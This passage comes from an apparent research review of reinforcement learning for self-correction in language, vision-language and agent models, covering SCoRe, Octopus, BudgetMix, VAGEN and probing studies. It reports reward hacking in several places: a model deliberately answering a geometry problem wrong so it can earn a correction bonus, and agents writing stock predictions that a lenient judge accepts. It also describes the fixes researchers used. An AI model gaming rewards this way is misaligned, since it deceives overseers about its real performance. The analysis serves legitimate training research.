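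Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model trains on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt. A model can get the full reward on the training problems by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, so the reward doesn't favour learning to correct.

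### Two training stages and a bonus

SCoRe's first stage holds the first attempt still while the second improves. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the rewards for the two attempts (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $x$ as the problem, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r_2] - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's first answers differ more from the base model's. The model can't raise its reward by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to improve its second ones.

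The second stage trains both attempts. The first attempt earns $r_1$, and the second earns its own reward plus a bonus for improvement:

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the bonus far outweighs the ordinary reward.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second | Sum | Sum if $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
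| Wrong | Right | 0 | $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | $-\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training credited the sum to both attempts, a model that could already answer correctly would get more reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it whenever $1+\alpha > 2$, or $\alpha > 1$. At $\alpha = 10$, this strategy would yield more reward even if the correction succeeded only one time in five.

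SCoRe doesn't reward the model for failing its first attempt on purpose, because the bonus applies only to the second attempt and each attempt's update uses only that attempt's own reward. A deliberately wrong first attempt therefore loses its reward of 1 and gains nothing, however large the bonus $\alpha$ is. Suppose instead that the first attempt also received the second attempt's reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If the second attempt will be right either way, the first attempt earns $1+\gamma$ for a right answer and $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ for a wrong one, so deliberate failure earns more when $\alpha\gamma > 1$. SCoRe corresponds to $\gamma = 0$. Kumar and colleagues also tried $\gamma = 0.8$ with $\alpha = 1$, just under this threshold, and the model collapsed into repeating its first answer.

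The bonus resembles the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, with $\alpha r$ as the potential, but it lacks the matching reward of $\alpha$ for a correct first answer. With that reward, the bonuses would add up to $\alpha r_2$ whether or not the first answer was correct, so the model would gain nothing from an early mistake.

### What SCoRe improved

On 500 MATH test problems, the model corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 right answers wrong when it revised its work before training. After training with SCoRe, it corrected 29 and made 7 wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping right answers, although the trained model also had fewer wrong first answers to correct (200 instead of 237).

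The results on code show more actual repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, the share of programs that were wrong at the first attempt and right at the second rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share that were right at first and then wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Accuracy at the second attempt rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Accuracy at the first attempt fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, but this is a difference of about two programs and hardly evidence that the model failed deliberately.

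On MATH, leaving out the bonus lowered the second-attempt score from 64.4% to 62.6%, and leaving out the first stage lowered it to 61.4%. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single attempt, it had the highest first-attempt score, 61.8%, but its score fell to 59.4% after it revised its answers.

Self-correction with SCoRe also outperforms majority voting when both generate the same number of answers, which earlier methods failed to do. A majority vote among 32 independent answers per problem improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting improved it by 10.5.

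It is less clear that the model learned to judge its answers. Abbasloo and Cheng (*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, 2026) applied SCoRe to two open models and had other models argue against their answers. SCoRe improved the first answers, but the trained models abandoned correct answers when given wrong arguments about as often as before. Resisting an argument differs from reviewing one's own work alone, but a model that could judge its answers well should have done better at both. Abbasloo and Cheng got a large improvement from a reward that penalizes both abandoning a correct answer and refusing a valid correction.

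### Telling the model that it was wrong

Without feedback on its first answer, a model has good reason to repeat it. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, on 8,000 mathematics questions, allowing between one and five attempts on each. After a wrong answer, they told the model that it was wrong and how many attempts remained. A right answer earned +1 on any attempt, a wrong answer in the correct format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. They trained a second copy of the model on the same questions with one attempt each.

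| Training | One attempt (%) | Two attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.3 | 43.2 |
| Several attempts | 45.6 | 52.5 |

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with one attempt per question fixed fewer than 2% of its wrong answers on the second try, even though it had been told they were wrong. The model trained with multiple attempts fixed about 13%, and its accuracy reached 53.8% with four attempts.

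The exchange in this experiment ends as soon as an answer is right, so the model can't revise a correct answer into a wrong one, and the results don't measure whether it can detect errors. Ordinary outcome training on single answers left this model very poor at using the information that it had failed, and practice with failure helped. It is unclear how much of the gain came from analysing the failed attempt, since a model could also do better simply by trying something different each time.

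### Creating corrections for vision-language models

Models that reason over images have a similar problem, and outcome reward gives them few examples of successful correction to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) took a vision-language model that had already been trained to reason, let it finish its answer, and added "Wait" to make it continue. About 20% of the answers were wrong, but only 0.3% of all answers went from wrong to right. The same word had a strong effect on Tsui's models, but their errors were planted and often trivial, whereas the errors here remained after a long stretch of reasoning. Prompting a model to reflect during reinforcement learning raised the share of successful corrections to just under 1%.

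Octopus, a 2026 method, builds corrections from rollouts, the attempts that training already generates. Each rollout contains an answer, a marker and a second complete answer. Octopus can join any first answer to any second answer, so eight rollouts give 64 combinations. If four rollouts are wrong both times and four are right both times, none contains a correction, but 16 of the combinations go from wrong to right. Octopus keeps the eight original rollouts and adds eight combinations, chosen to balance successes and failures, with preference for those that go from wrong to right. It cannot build corrections if all the answers are right or all are wrong.

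The researchers also tried rewarding a correction (1.0) more than two right answers (0.75). This time a single score applied to the whole response, so the first answer shared in the reward for the correction. After about 200 training steps, the model learned to give a wrong first answer and then correct it. In one geometry problem, it worked out that the length was 10, which was option B, but answered D and then changed its answer to B.

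To prevent this, Octopus at first trains only the second answer and keeps the first close to the original model's, much like SCoRe's first stage. Later it also trains the first answer, but only in examples where both answers are right or both are wrong, so a successful correction never reinforces the mistake before it.

Octopus raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct over seven benchmarks from 62.2 to 71.7. Most of that gain doesn't depend on self-correction, because ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per problem reached 70.7. Octopus generated only eight rollouts per problem and took 72% as long per training step. The score was 67.4 without the combinations and 68.6 when they were chosen at random, so the choice of examples mattered. The model was first fine-tuned on 10,000 examples whose second answers came from a larger model with access to the solutions, but this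 step alone raised the score only to 63.4.

In an Octopus combination, the second answer was not written in response to the first. Such an example can teach a model to solve the problem again from the beginning, but it doesn't show how to find a particular mistake. The trained model sometimes seems to find one anyway. Asked how many years on a chart were above 4%, it first left out a year at 4.1%. It recounted within the same answer and missed the year again, but after the marker it included the year, with a remark that it had been overlooked. It is unclear whether such remarks are evidence that the model detected its mistake, and the same question arises with the "aha" moments of reasoning models.

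*MM-ReCoder* (2026) extends this kind of training to images and code. It uses GRPO to train self-correction in models that write code to reproduce a chart. In earlier tests on this task, only very large models could correct their own work.

### From answers to actions

Kumar and colleagues also gave their models faulty programs written by another model. Pair-SFT fixed 59.8% of them, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. This difference between a model's own errors and other errors probably applies to agents too, so an agent could do well on planted errors, or on recorded examples of recovery, and still handle its own mistakes badly.

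For agents too, it matters to count both the wrong actions they fix and the right ones they spoil. If 98% of an agent's actions are right and it reconsiders every one, it has to fix wrong actions at 49 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even, assuming both kinds of change matter equally.

The tendency to repeat the first answer may be a smaller problem for agents. A model that answers questions can always repeat its first answer without penalty, and that answer is often right. An agent that keeps repeating a mistake, such as typing airport codes into the address bar, usually earns no reward.

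Octopus's way of creating examples is hard to transfer to agents, because an agent's repair has to start from the page or file that its mistake left behind, whereas a second answer makes sense after almost any first answer to the same question. Researchers could join parts of two agent runs only where both had reached the same state, and even then the agent's memory of its earlier steps would differ between the runs.

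An agent also receives more information than SCoRe's model did, but usually less than Chung and colleagues' model, which was told that its answer was wrong. In both experiments, a prompt told the model to try again, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to decide for itself when to stop and check.

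## Text agents before and after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of a base model and its trained version from identical states. The trained model did no better in ordinary situations but clearly better after a mistake.

The researchers mostly trained Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They used GRPO, GiGPO or PPO on five kinds of task, and checked some results on two 8-billion-parameter models from other families.

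| Task | What the agent does | Interaction budget (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Crosses a grid to reach a goal | 70 |
| DeepCoder-MT | Writes a program, reads the test results, revises it | 10 |
| BFCL-v3 | Calls software tools over a long exchange | 24 |
| InterCode-SQL | Queries a database | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | Works at a command line | 50 |

### Two models in the same state

After a few turns, two agents working on the same task are usually in different states, and one may seem worse only because its state is harder. To compare the models in the same states, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states, half from the base model's runs and half from the trained model's, each with its full history. In every state, they sampled 16 actions from each model and averaged the scores.

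Scoring a single action requires a reliable standard, which only two of the tasks offer. In FrozenLake every move has a predictable effect, so one can work backwards from the goal and calculate exactly what each move is worth:

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r + 0.95\,\max_{a'} Q^*_{h-1}(s',a')$$

Here $h$ is the number of turns left, $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the square the move leads to. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the agent is five steps away. A move towards the goal leaves four steps and is worth $0.95^4 = 0.81$. A move away leaves six and is worth $0.95^6 = 0.74$, or nothing if the agent has fewer than six turns left. In DeepCoder-MT, an action's score is the share of unit tests that the submitted program passes.

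To create error states in FrozenLake, the researchers stopped a run at a random point, made a random move, and kept the result if the move lengthened the shortest path to the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the current program and kept the versions that passed fewer tests than before. They describe both procedures as proxies for real errors.

| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
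|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states in which the trained model acts better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states in which the trained model acts better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, base model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The first two rows count states, some of which may be ties, so 42.8% doesn't mean the base model acted better in the other 57.2%. But the trained model's average score in ordinary states was also no higher than the base model's, and if anything slightly lower. The trained model gained an advantage only after the early turns of a run.

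Zhu and colleagues also tested errors that the models had made themselves. They took 191 unfinished BFCL runs that contained a faulty tool call, 100 from the base model and 91 from the trained one, and had both models continue each run for one action. The trained model corrected 79 of the faulty calls (41.4%) and the base model corrected 52 (27.2%). In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support. These rates combine errors from both models' runs, so they don't show how well the trained model corrects its own errors.

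### When turns run short

An agent that relies on repairs needs enough turns to make them. Zhu and colleagues cut the interaction budget and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved with a quarter of the budget and with the full budget. They developed BudgetMix, a variant of the training, to address this problem.

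| Task | Budget | Base model | Standard GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL-v3 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Standard training improved scores on every task when the agent had all its turns, but with a quarter of them, the trained model did worse than the base model on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. With a quarter of the turns, training lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score on DeepCoder-MT from 42.8% to 31.5%, an even bigger drop than the smaller model's. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but this can't explain why training lowered the programming scores, since an agent could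 in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of a single action gradually fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the fall by sampling eight actions from each of 512 fixed states at every checkpoint. All of these states came from the base model's runs, so part of the fall may be because the model had to continue from programs it would no longer have written. This objection applies less to the comparison above, which drew states equally from both models and found a difference in the same direction.

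One would expect this if outcome reward stops discouraging errors once the agent can repair them, as in the four attempts at the Delta booking. With ten turns available, submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail is a reasonable way to write a program, so the habit may not be a fault. But it is dangerous for actions that can't be undone, such as payments or database deletions.

BudgetMix changes only how many turns the agent gets in training. For each task, the trainer picks a budget at random from ten levels, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and all attempts in the group share it. The prompt states the total and how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns earns zero. On DeepCoder-MT, the budget therefore ranges from one turn to ten. A mistake usually means failure when the budget is small, so the reward again favours getting the action right the first time. The agent still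 practises long runs and repairs on tasks with larger budgets.

Averaged over the four tasks, both model sizes and all three algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the turn budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and a little over one at the full budget. The quality of individual actions stayed the same or rose slightly. Some of this gain may come from learning to use the turn budget stated in the prompt. In standard training, the prompt always stated the full budget, so those agents had never begun a task with only a few turns.

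Rewarding each step accurately also works, where it is possible. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues used the exact value of each move as a step reward, and the trained model then kept its advantage under tight budgets. GiGPO and PPO, with their finer credit, also helped there. At a quarter of the budget, they brought Qwen3-4B to about 38%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. (For Qwen3-8B, GiGPO's 34.6% was barely above the base model's 34.0%.)

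On BFCL the same two algorithms reached only 3.4% and 4.2%, against 3.0% for the base model. Nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call as they can for a move on a grid. The researchers had a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings did not reliably help either. It had to rate each action without seeing the result or the agent's later turns, which often reveal whether an earlier call was right.

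### New abilities or greater reliability

If an agent repairs more errors after training, it may have learned to make repairs that the base model could not, or training may have made the base model's occasional repairs more frequent. Researchers have debated this question since 2025, mostly about models that give a single answer.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models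 better at finding solutions the base models could already find, but had also made them unable to find some of those solutions. They suggested multi-turn interaction as one possible way to overcome this limit.

To test that possibility, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, added the interaction budget to the measure. Pass@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most $T$ rounds of interaction. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a problem with that budget and $c$ succeed, the estimate is

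$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, all fail. With two successes in eight attempts, Pass@(1,T) is 25% and Pass@(4,T) is $1 - 15/70 \approx 79\%$.

Suppose that three agents each make eight attempts at two questions, with up to two searches per attempt.

| Agent | Question 1 | Question 2 | Pass@(1,2) | Pass@(8,2) |
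|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 of 8 right | 0 of 8 right | 12.5% | 50% |
| Trained, more reliable | 6 of 8 right | 0 of 8 right | 37.5% | 50% |
| Trained, wider reach | 2 of 8 right | 1 of 8 right | 18.75% | 100% |

The more reliable agent scores highest on a single attempt, but with eight attempts it only matches the base model, while the last agent has solved a question that the base model never did. Varying $T$ shows whether interaction matters. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to search for the film and then for the director. If it gets only one search, extra attempts may not help.

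Zhu and colleagues used the same measure. They found that with the full interaction budget, their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models on all the tasks in the table at the start of this section as the number of attempts rose to 128.

Zhai and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate expert trajectories for 200 questions, and one trained on the same 200 questions using GRPO with an outcome reward. The agents answered questions by searching a set of ten paragraphs. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

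| Problems | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions that need two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions whose second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning widened the range of questions the agent could solve, and supervised fine-tuning narrowed it. On a single attempt, the base model was right 36.3% of the time and the agent trained by reinforcement learning 33.5%. The agent trained by reinforcement learning overtook the base model at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen.

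These differences rest on very few questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If chance alone decided those six, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training, where the split was nine questions to one and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The result also depends on when training stopped, because the same agent solved 78 questions when tested 150 training steps earlier. Most of the questions did not strictly require two searches, since the base model solved 67 of them when it was allowed only one.

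Zhai and colleagues attribute the contrast to the learning signal, because both versions trained on the same questions. But the expert trajectories all followed a fixed template of searching for the exact titles of the right paragraphs. After imitating them, the model produced about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. More varied examples might have done less harm. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in single-answer reasoning, where supervised fine-tuning added correct lines of reasoning and reinforcement learning mainly removed incorrect ones.

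The two sides of the dispute are closer than they appear, because "cannot solve" in these experiments means "did not solve in a fixed number of attempts", such as 64. If a base model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 96%. The question then counts as newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it given enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves think this is roughly what happened, and that training shifted probability towards useful strategies the base model already had.

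Long tasks magnify such shifts. An agent that has to make ten good choices in a row succeeds in about 0.1% of runs if each choice has a 50% chance of being good, and in 35% if each has a 90% chance. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this on Terminal-Bench. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but over whole successful runs the two models' probabilities were far apart. However, only their measure for whole runs includes the reasoning text, so training may have changed what the agents wrote before acting more than it changed the actions.

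*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) examines when reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, the model also became able to solve harder ones. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to learn from. If this also holds for agents, reinforcement learning should mostly improve recovery from errors that the base model already sometimes corrects.

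Other work on single answers supports both sides. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can stay flat even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that became linked to reasoning only during reinforcement learning. However, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agent training, holds that the base model's limits remain largely intact.

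Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their base models on physics and mathematics problems. Problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain, after subtracting the problems that only the base model solved. Where the base model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change came from whether the model finished in time. Models trained with a generous token limit tended to write longer answers, and some then finished less often. Zhu and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern in their use of turns.

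### Good actions without detection

An agent can act better after an error without having noticed the error. In FrozenLake, the best move depends only on the map, the agent's square and the number of turns left, so an agent with no memory of its last move could still play perfectly after an error. During training, the agent attempted each map 16 times and must often have strayed from the shortest path. The test maps were new, but the agent already had experience of being off the direct route. The trained model may simply have learned to play well from such positions, whether or not a mistake had put it there.

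In DeepCoder-MT, the programming task, most ordinary states presumably contained a faulty program too, since a program that passes every test needs no further revision. The error states differed in that another model had just made the program worse. The agent could also see from the test results that something was wrong. The trained model's advantage may therefore lie in using feedback or in fixing code that it didn't write, neither of which requires the agent to find a mistake for itself.

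To separate detection from familiarity, an experimenter could keep the state the same and change only how the agent reached it. In FrozenLake, one run would bring the agent to a square with a step away from the goal. Another would begin farther off and bring it to the same square, with the same number of turns left, by steps that all led towards the goal. The best next move is identical in both. If $q$ is the average quality of a model's next move, the quantity of interest is

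$$D = \big(q^{\text{trained}}_{\text{wrong step}} - q^{\text{base}}_{\text{wrong step}}\big) - \big(q^{\text{trained}}_{\text{clean route}} - q^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean route}}\big)$$

Suppose the trained model chooses the best move 70% of the time after a wrong step, and the base model 55%. If the rates are also 70% and 55% after a route with no wrong steps, $D$ is zero and familiarity with the position explains the trained model's whole advantage. If the rates after such a route are instead 60% and 55%, $D$ is 10 points, and training has changed how the model responds to having made a mistake.

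For tool calls, an evaluation would also need to measure how often each model "corrects" a call that was right, by running both models from points where the last call was correct. It would also help to remove the error message from some of the faulty runs, leaving only the consequences of the error.

Familiarity can also be controlled for in training. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which taught agents to recover from errors in desktop software, trained a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. This separated the effect of learning to recover from the effect of extra practice. A similar control in FrozenLake would train a second agent from random starting squares, so that it met unusual positions without reaching them by mistake. If that agent did as well in error states as the first, practice with the positions would be enough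 to explain the first agent's performance there.

Another approach is to look for a change inside the model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the worked solutions of a model with 1 billion parameters. At 13 points during reinforcement learning, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect these mistakes from the model's internal activity. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes did no better at the end than at the start. For one type of mistake, they scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

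So a model can improve without representing errors more distinctly. But the accuracy gain was small, the task involved no interaction, and the first measurement came after 200 training steps, so an early change would have been missed. A probe also shows only that the information is present. Training could have taught the model to act on a signal it already had, which would count as better self-correction even though the probe's score did not change.

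Results are less favourable for errors that arise in ordinary runs than for Zhu and colleagues' error states. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Reinforce++, another policy-gradient algorithm, and examined its runs on BFCL and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled each error and whether the agent later repaired it. The base model repaired about 19% of its faulty steps. The trained model made fewer errors but repaired nearly the same share of them. This is nearly the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' result, in which recovery improved but single actions did not.

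The results may differ because the studies tested different errors. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same faulty tool calls, whereas Li and Cai tested each model only on its own errors. If training removed the easy errors, the trained model had harder ones left to repair, so an unchanged repair rate could hide some improvement. Li and Cai's judge also counted errors that may not trigger an error message, such as acting on an account without verifying the customer's identity. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could give both models the errors that each had made, then report the results separately by which model made the error and whether it triggered an error message.

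## Vision-language agents before and after reinforcement learning

When a command fails, a text agent often gets an error message, but an agent that works from images gets only another image, with no label marking the last action as a mistake. To correct itself, the agent has to see the relevant detail, compare it with what it expected, and choose an action that fixes the mismatch. On the Delta site, for example, it has to read "SEA" in the address bar, work out that the letters belong in the departure field, and go back to the form.

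An agent can therefore fail to correct an error because of poor perception, comparison or planning, and a higher recovery rate doesn't show which of these improved. Suppose an agent sees the relevant detail after 90% of its errors, notices the mismatch in 60% of those cases and picks a suitable repair for 80% of the mismatches it notices. It recovers from about 43% of its errors. If training makes its choice of repair perfect, recovery rises to 54%, although the agent notices no more errors than before.

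### Training agents to describe and predict

Wang and colleagues, whose VAGEN framework introduced the two-level advantage estimation described earlier, tested whether agents do better when they must state what they see and what they expect to happen. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small, 3-billion-parameter model, on five tasks.

| Task | What the agent does | Most turns | Most actions per turn |
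|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target in a grid | 3 | 3 |
| FrozenLake | Crosses a grid without falling into a hole | 3 | 3 |
| Navigation | Finds an object in simulated rooms, seen in first person | 4 | 5 |
| PrimitiveSkill | Moves objects with a robot arm | 3 | 2 |
| SVG Reconstruction | Writes drawing code that reproduces an image | 2 | One program |

They compared five formats for the agent's output: an action with no reasoning, free-form reasoning, a description of the current state, a prediction of the next state, and both a description and a prediction. In the full method, a language model judged the descriptions and predictions against the true state. The agent could earn up to 0.5 per turn for each, compared with 10 for completing the task. The scores below are success rates on a scale from 0 to 1, except for SVG Reconstruction, where they measure how closely the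 drawing resembles the original.

| Training format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | SVG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| State only | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Prediction only | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| State and prediction | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
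| Full method | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The untrained model averaged 0.21, and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, averaged 0.75. Much of the advantage of describing and predicting over free reasoning comes from the robot arm task. On the other four tasks, describing and predicting averaged 0.72 and free reasoning averaged 0.68. The robot arm scores on individual skills are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each was measured on few test episodes. The full method's further gain comes mostly from Sokoban.

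### What a stated prediction could reveal

An agent that writes down what it expects could use the prediction to catch its own errors. In VAGEN's grid games, every move has a fixed effect, so if the agent predicts that the box will be on the target and then sees the box one square to the left, the agent must have misread an image or misjudged a move.

This check would miss some errors and raise false alarms. An agent that pushes a box into a corner may correctly predict that the box will end up there, so the check finds no mismatch even though the puzzle can no longer be solved. The rate of false alarms depends on how well the agent sees. Suppose its descriptions and its predictions are each right 90% of the time, independently. They will then disagree on about 19% of turns even when nothing has gone wrong. If a robot's gripper slips on 5% of turns and every slip produces a mismatch, only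 about one mismatch in five comes from a real slip.

VAGEN doesn't require the agent to make this comparison. At each turn the agent writes a fresh description from the new image. Its earlier prediction is still in its context, so it could compare the two, but the format has no place for a comparison and the agent gets no extra reward for making one. During training, the judge compares the description and the prediction with the true state, not with each other. Wang and colleagues evaluated the agents by task success and image similarity, so their results don't show whether the agents noticed or repaired mistakes.

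The tasks also leave little room to correct mistakes. A Sokoban puzzle needs at least five moves, and the agent gets at most nine, in three batches. It doesn't see a new image until a batch is finished, so a mistake on the first move can spoil the next two before the agent can notice it.

Comparison would be easiest if the agent recorded positions as coordinates, but requiring this in Sokoban lowered success from 0.61 to 0.28, probably because the model was bad at reading exact positions from an image. With the robot arm, where the prompt supplied the objects' positions, coordinates did slightly better than ordinary language (0.94 versus 0.91).

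### Stock phrases and a lenient judge

During training, the agents' reasoning became shorter and more uniform. Early on, a navigation agent described a phone on a table in the middle of the room, next to a trash can. Later in training, agents wrote sentences such as "I will move forward-left to reach the pot" and changed little except the direction and the object. The entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, fell steadily. This happened with and without the reward for descriptions and predictions, so that reward can't be the only cause.

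A stock sentence may be all the agent needs to choose a direction, but in FrozenLake agents also learned sentences that the judge accepted even though they didn't describe the situation. The judge's lenient instructions were to accept any prediction if the player had reached the goal, and otherwise to accept any prediction whose direction fitted the way to the goal. Late in training, agents wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift marks the goal) both when the player was there and when the gift was still above and to the right. Such a prediction is useless for detecting errors, because an agent that always predicts arrival will find a mismatch after every turn except the last, whether or not it has made a mistake.

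To make the reward harder to exploit, Wang and colleagues had a language model convert the agent's text into a list of objects and relations, which a program then compared with the true state. The program computed an F1 score, which combines how much of the agent's list is correct with how much of the true state it covers. In Sokoban, the agent lost 0.1 reward if it used one of its most frequent sentences and the score was below 0.7. A stock sentence that happened to fit the state carried no penalty. That is reasonable for a reward, but it makes even a correct description weak evidence that the agent examined the image.

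### Whether training improves what agents see

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested perception separately from action. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on FrozenLake, Sokoban, Navigation and EzPoints, a card game in which the agent builds an expression that equals 12. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% on FrozenLake, from 13.5% to 80.4% on Sokoban and from 1.6% to 81.3% on EzPoints.

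At several points during training, the model also answered questions about single images from the games, such as how many holes or boxes there were or what number a card showed. Accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert runs per environment brought no such improvement.

To find where the improvement arose, the researchers trained probes to answer the same questions from the model's internal activity. They placed one probe after the vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers, and two in the layers that process language.

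| Location of the probe | FrozenLake (%) | Sokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, range during training | 65.6–68.9 | 20.7–23.6 |
| Middle language layer, before training and at its best | 80.6 → 93.3 | 47.9 → 63.6 |
| Last language layer, before training and at its best | 80.6 → 85.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved the use of visual information more than perception. The untrained model's answers support this, because it often had the information it needed and still answered incorrectly. It counted the holes in FrozenLake correctly in 28.9% of images, while the probe in its middle layer was correct in 80.6%.

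The flat scores for the vision encoder are weaker evidence. The later layers get all their information about the image through the encoder, so in Sokoban the encoder's output must have contained more than the probe could extract from it. This kind of probe found no improvement in the encoder, but the encoder may still have changed.

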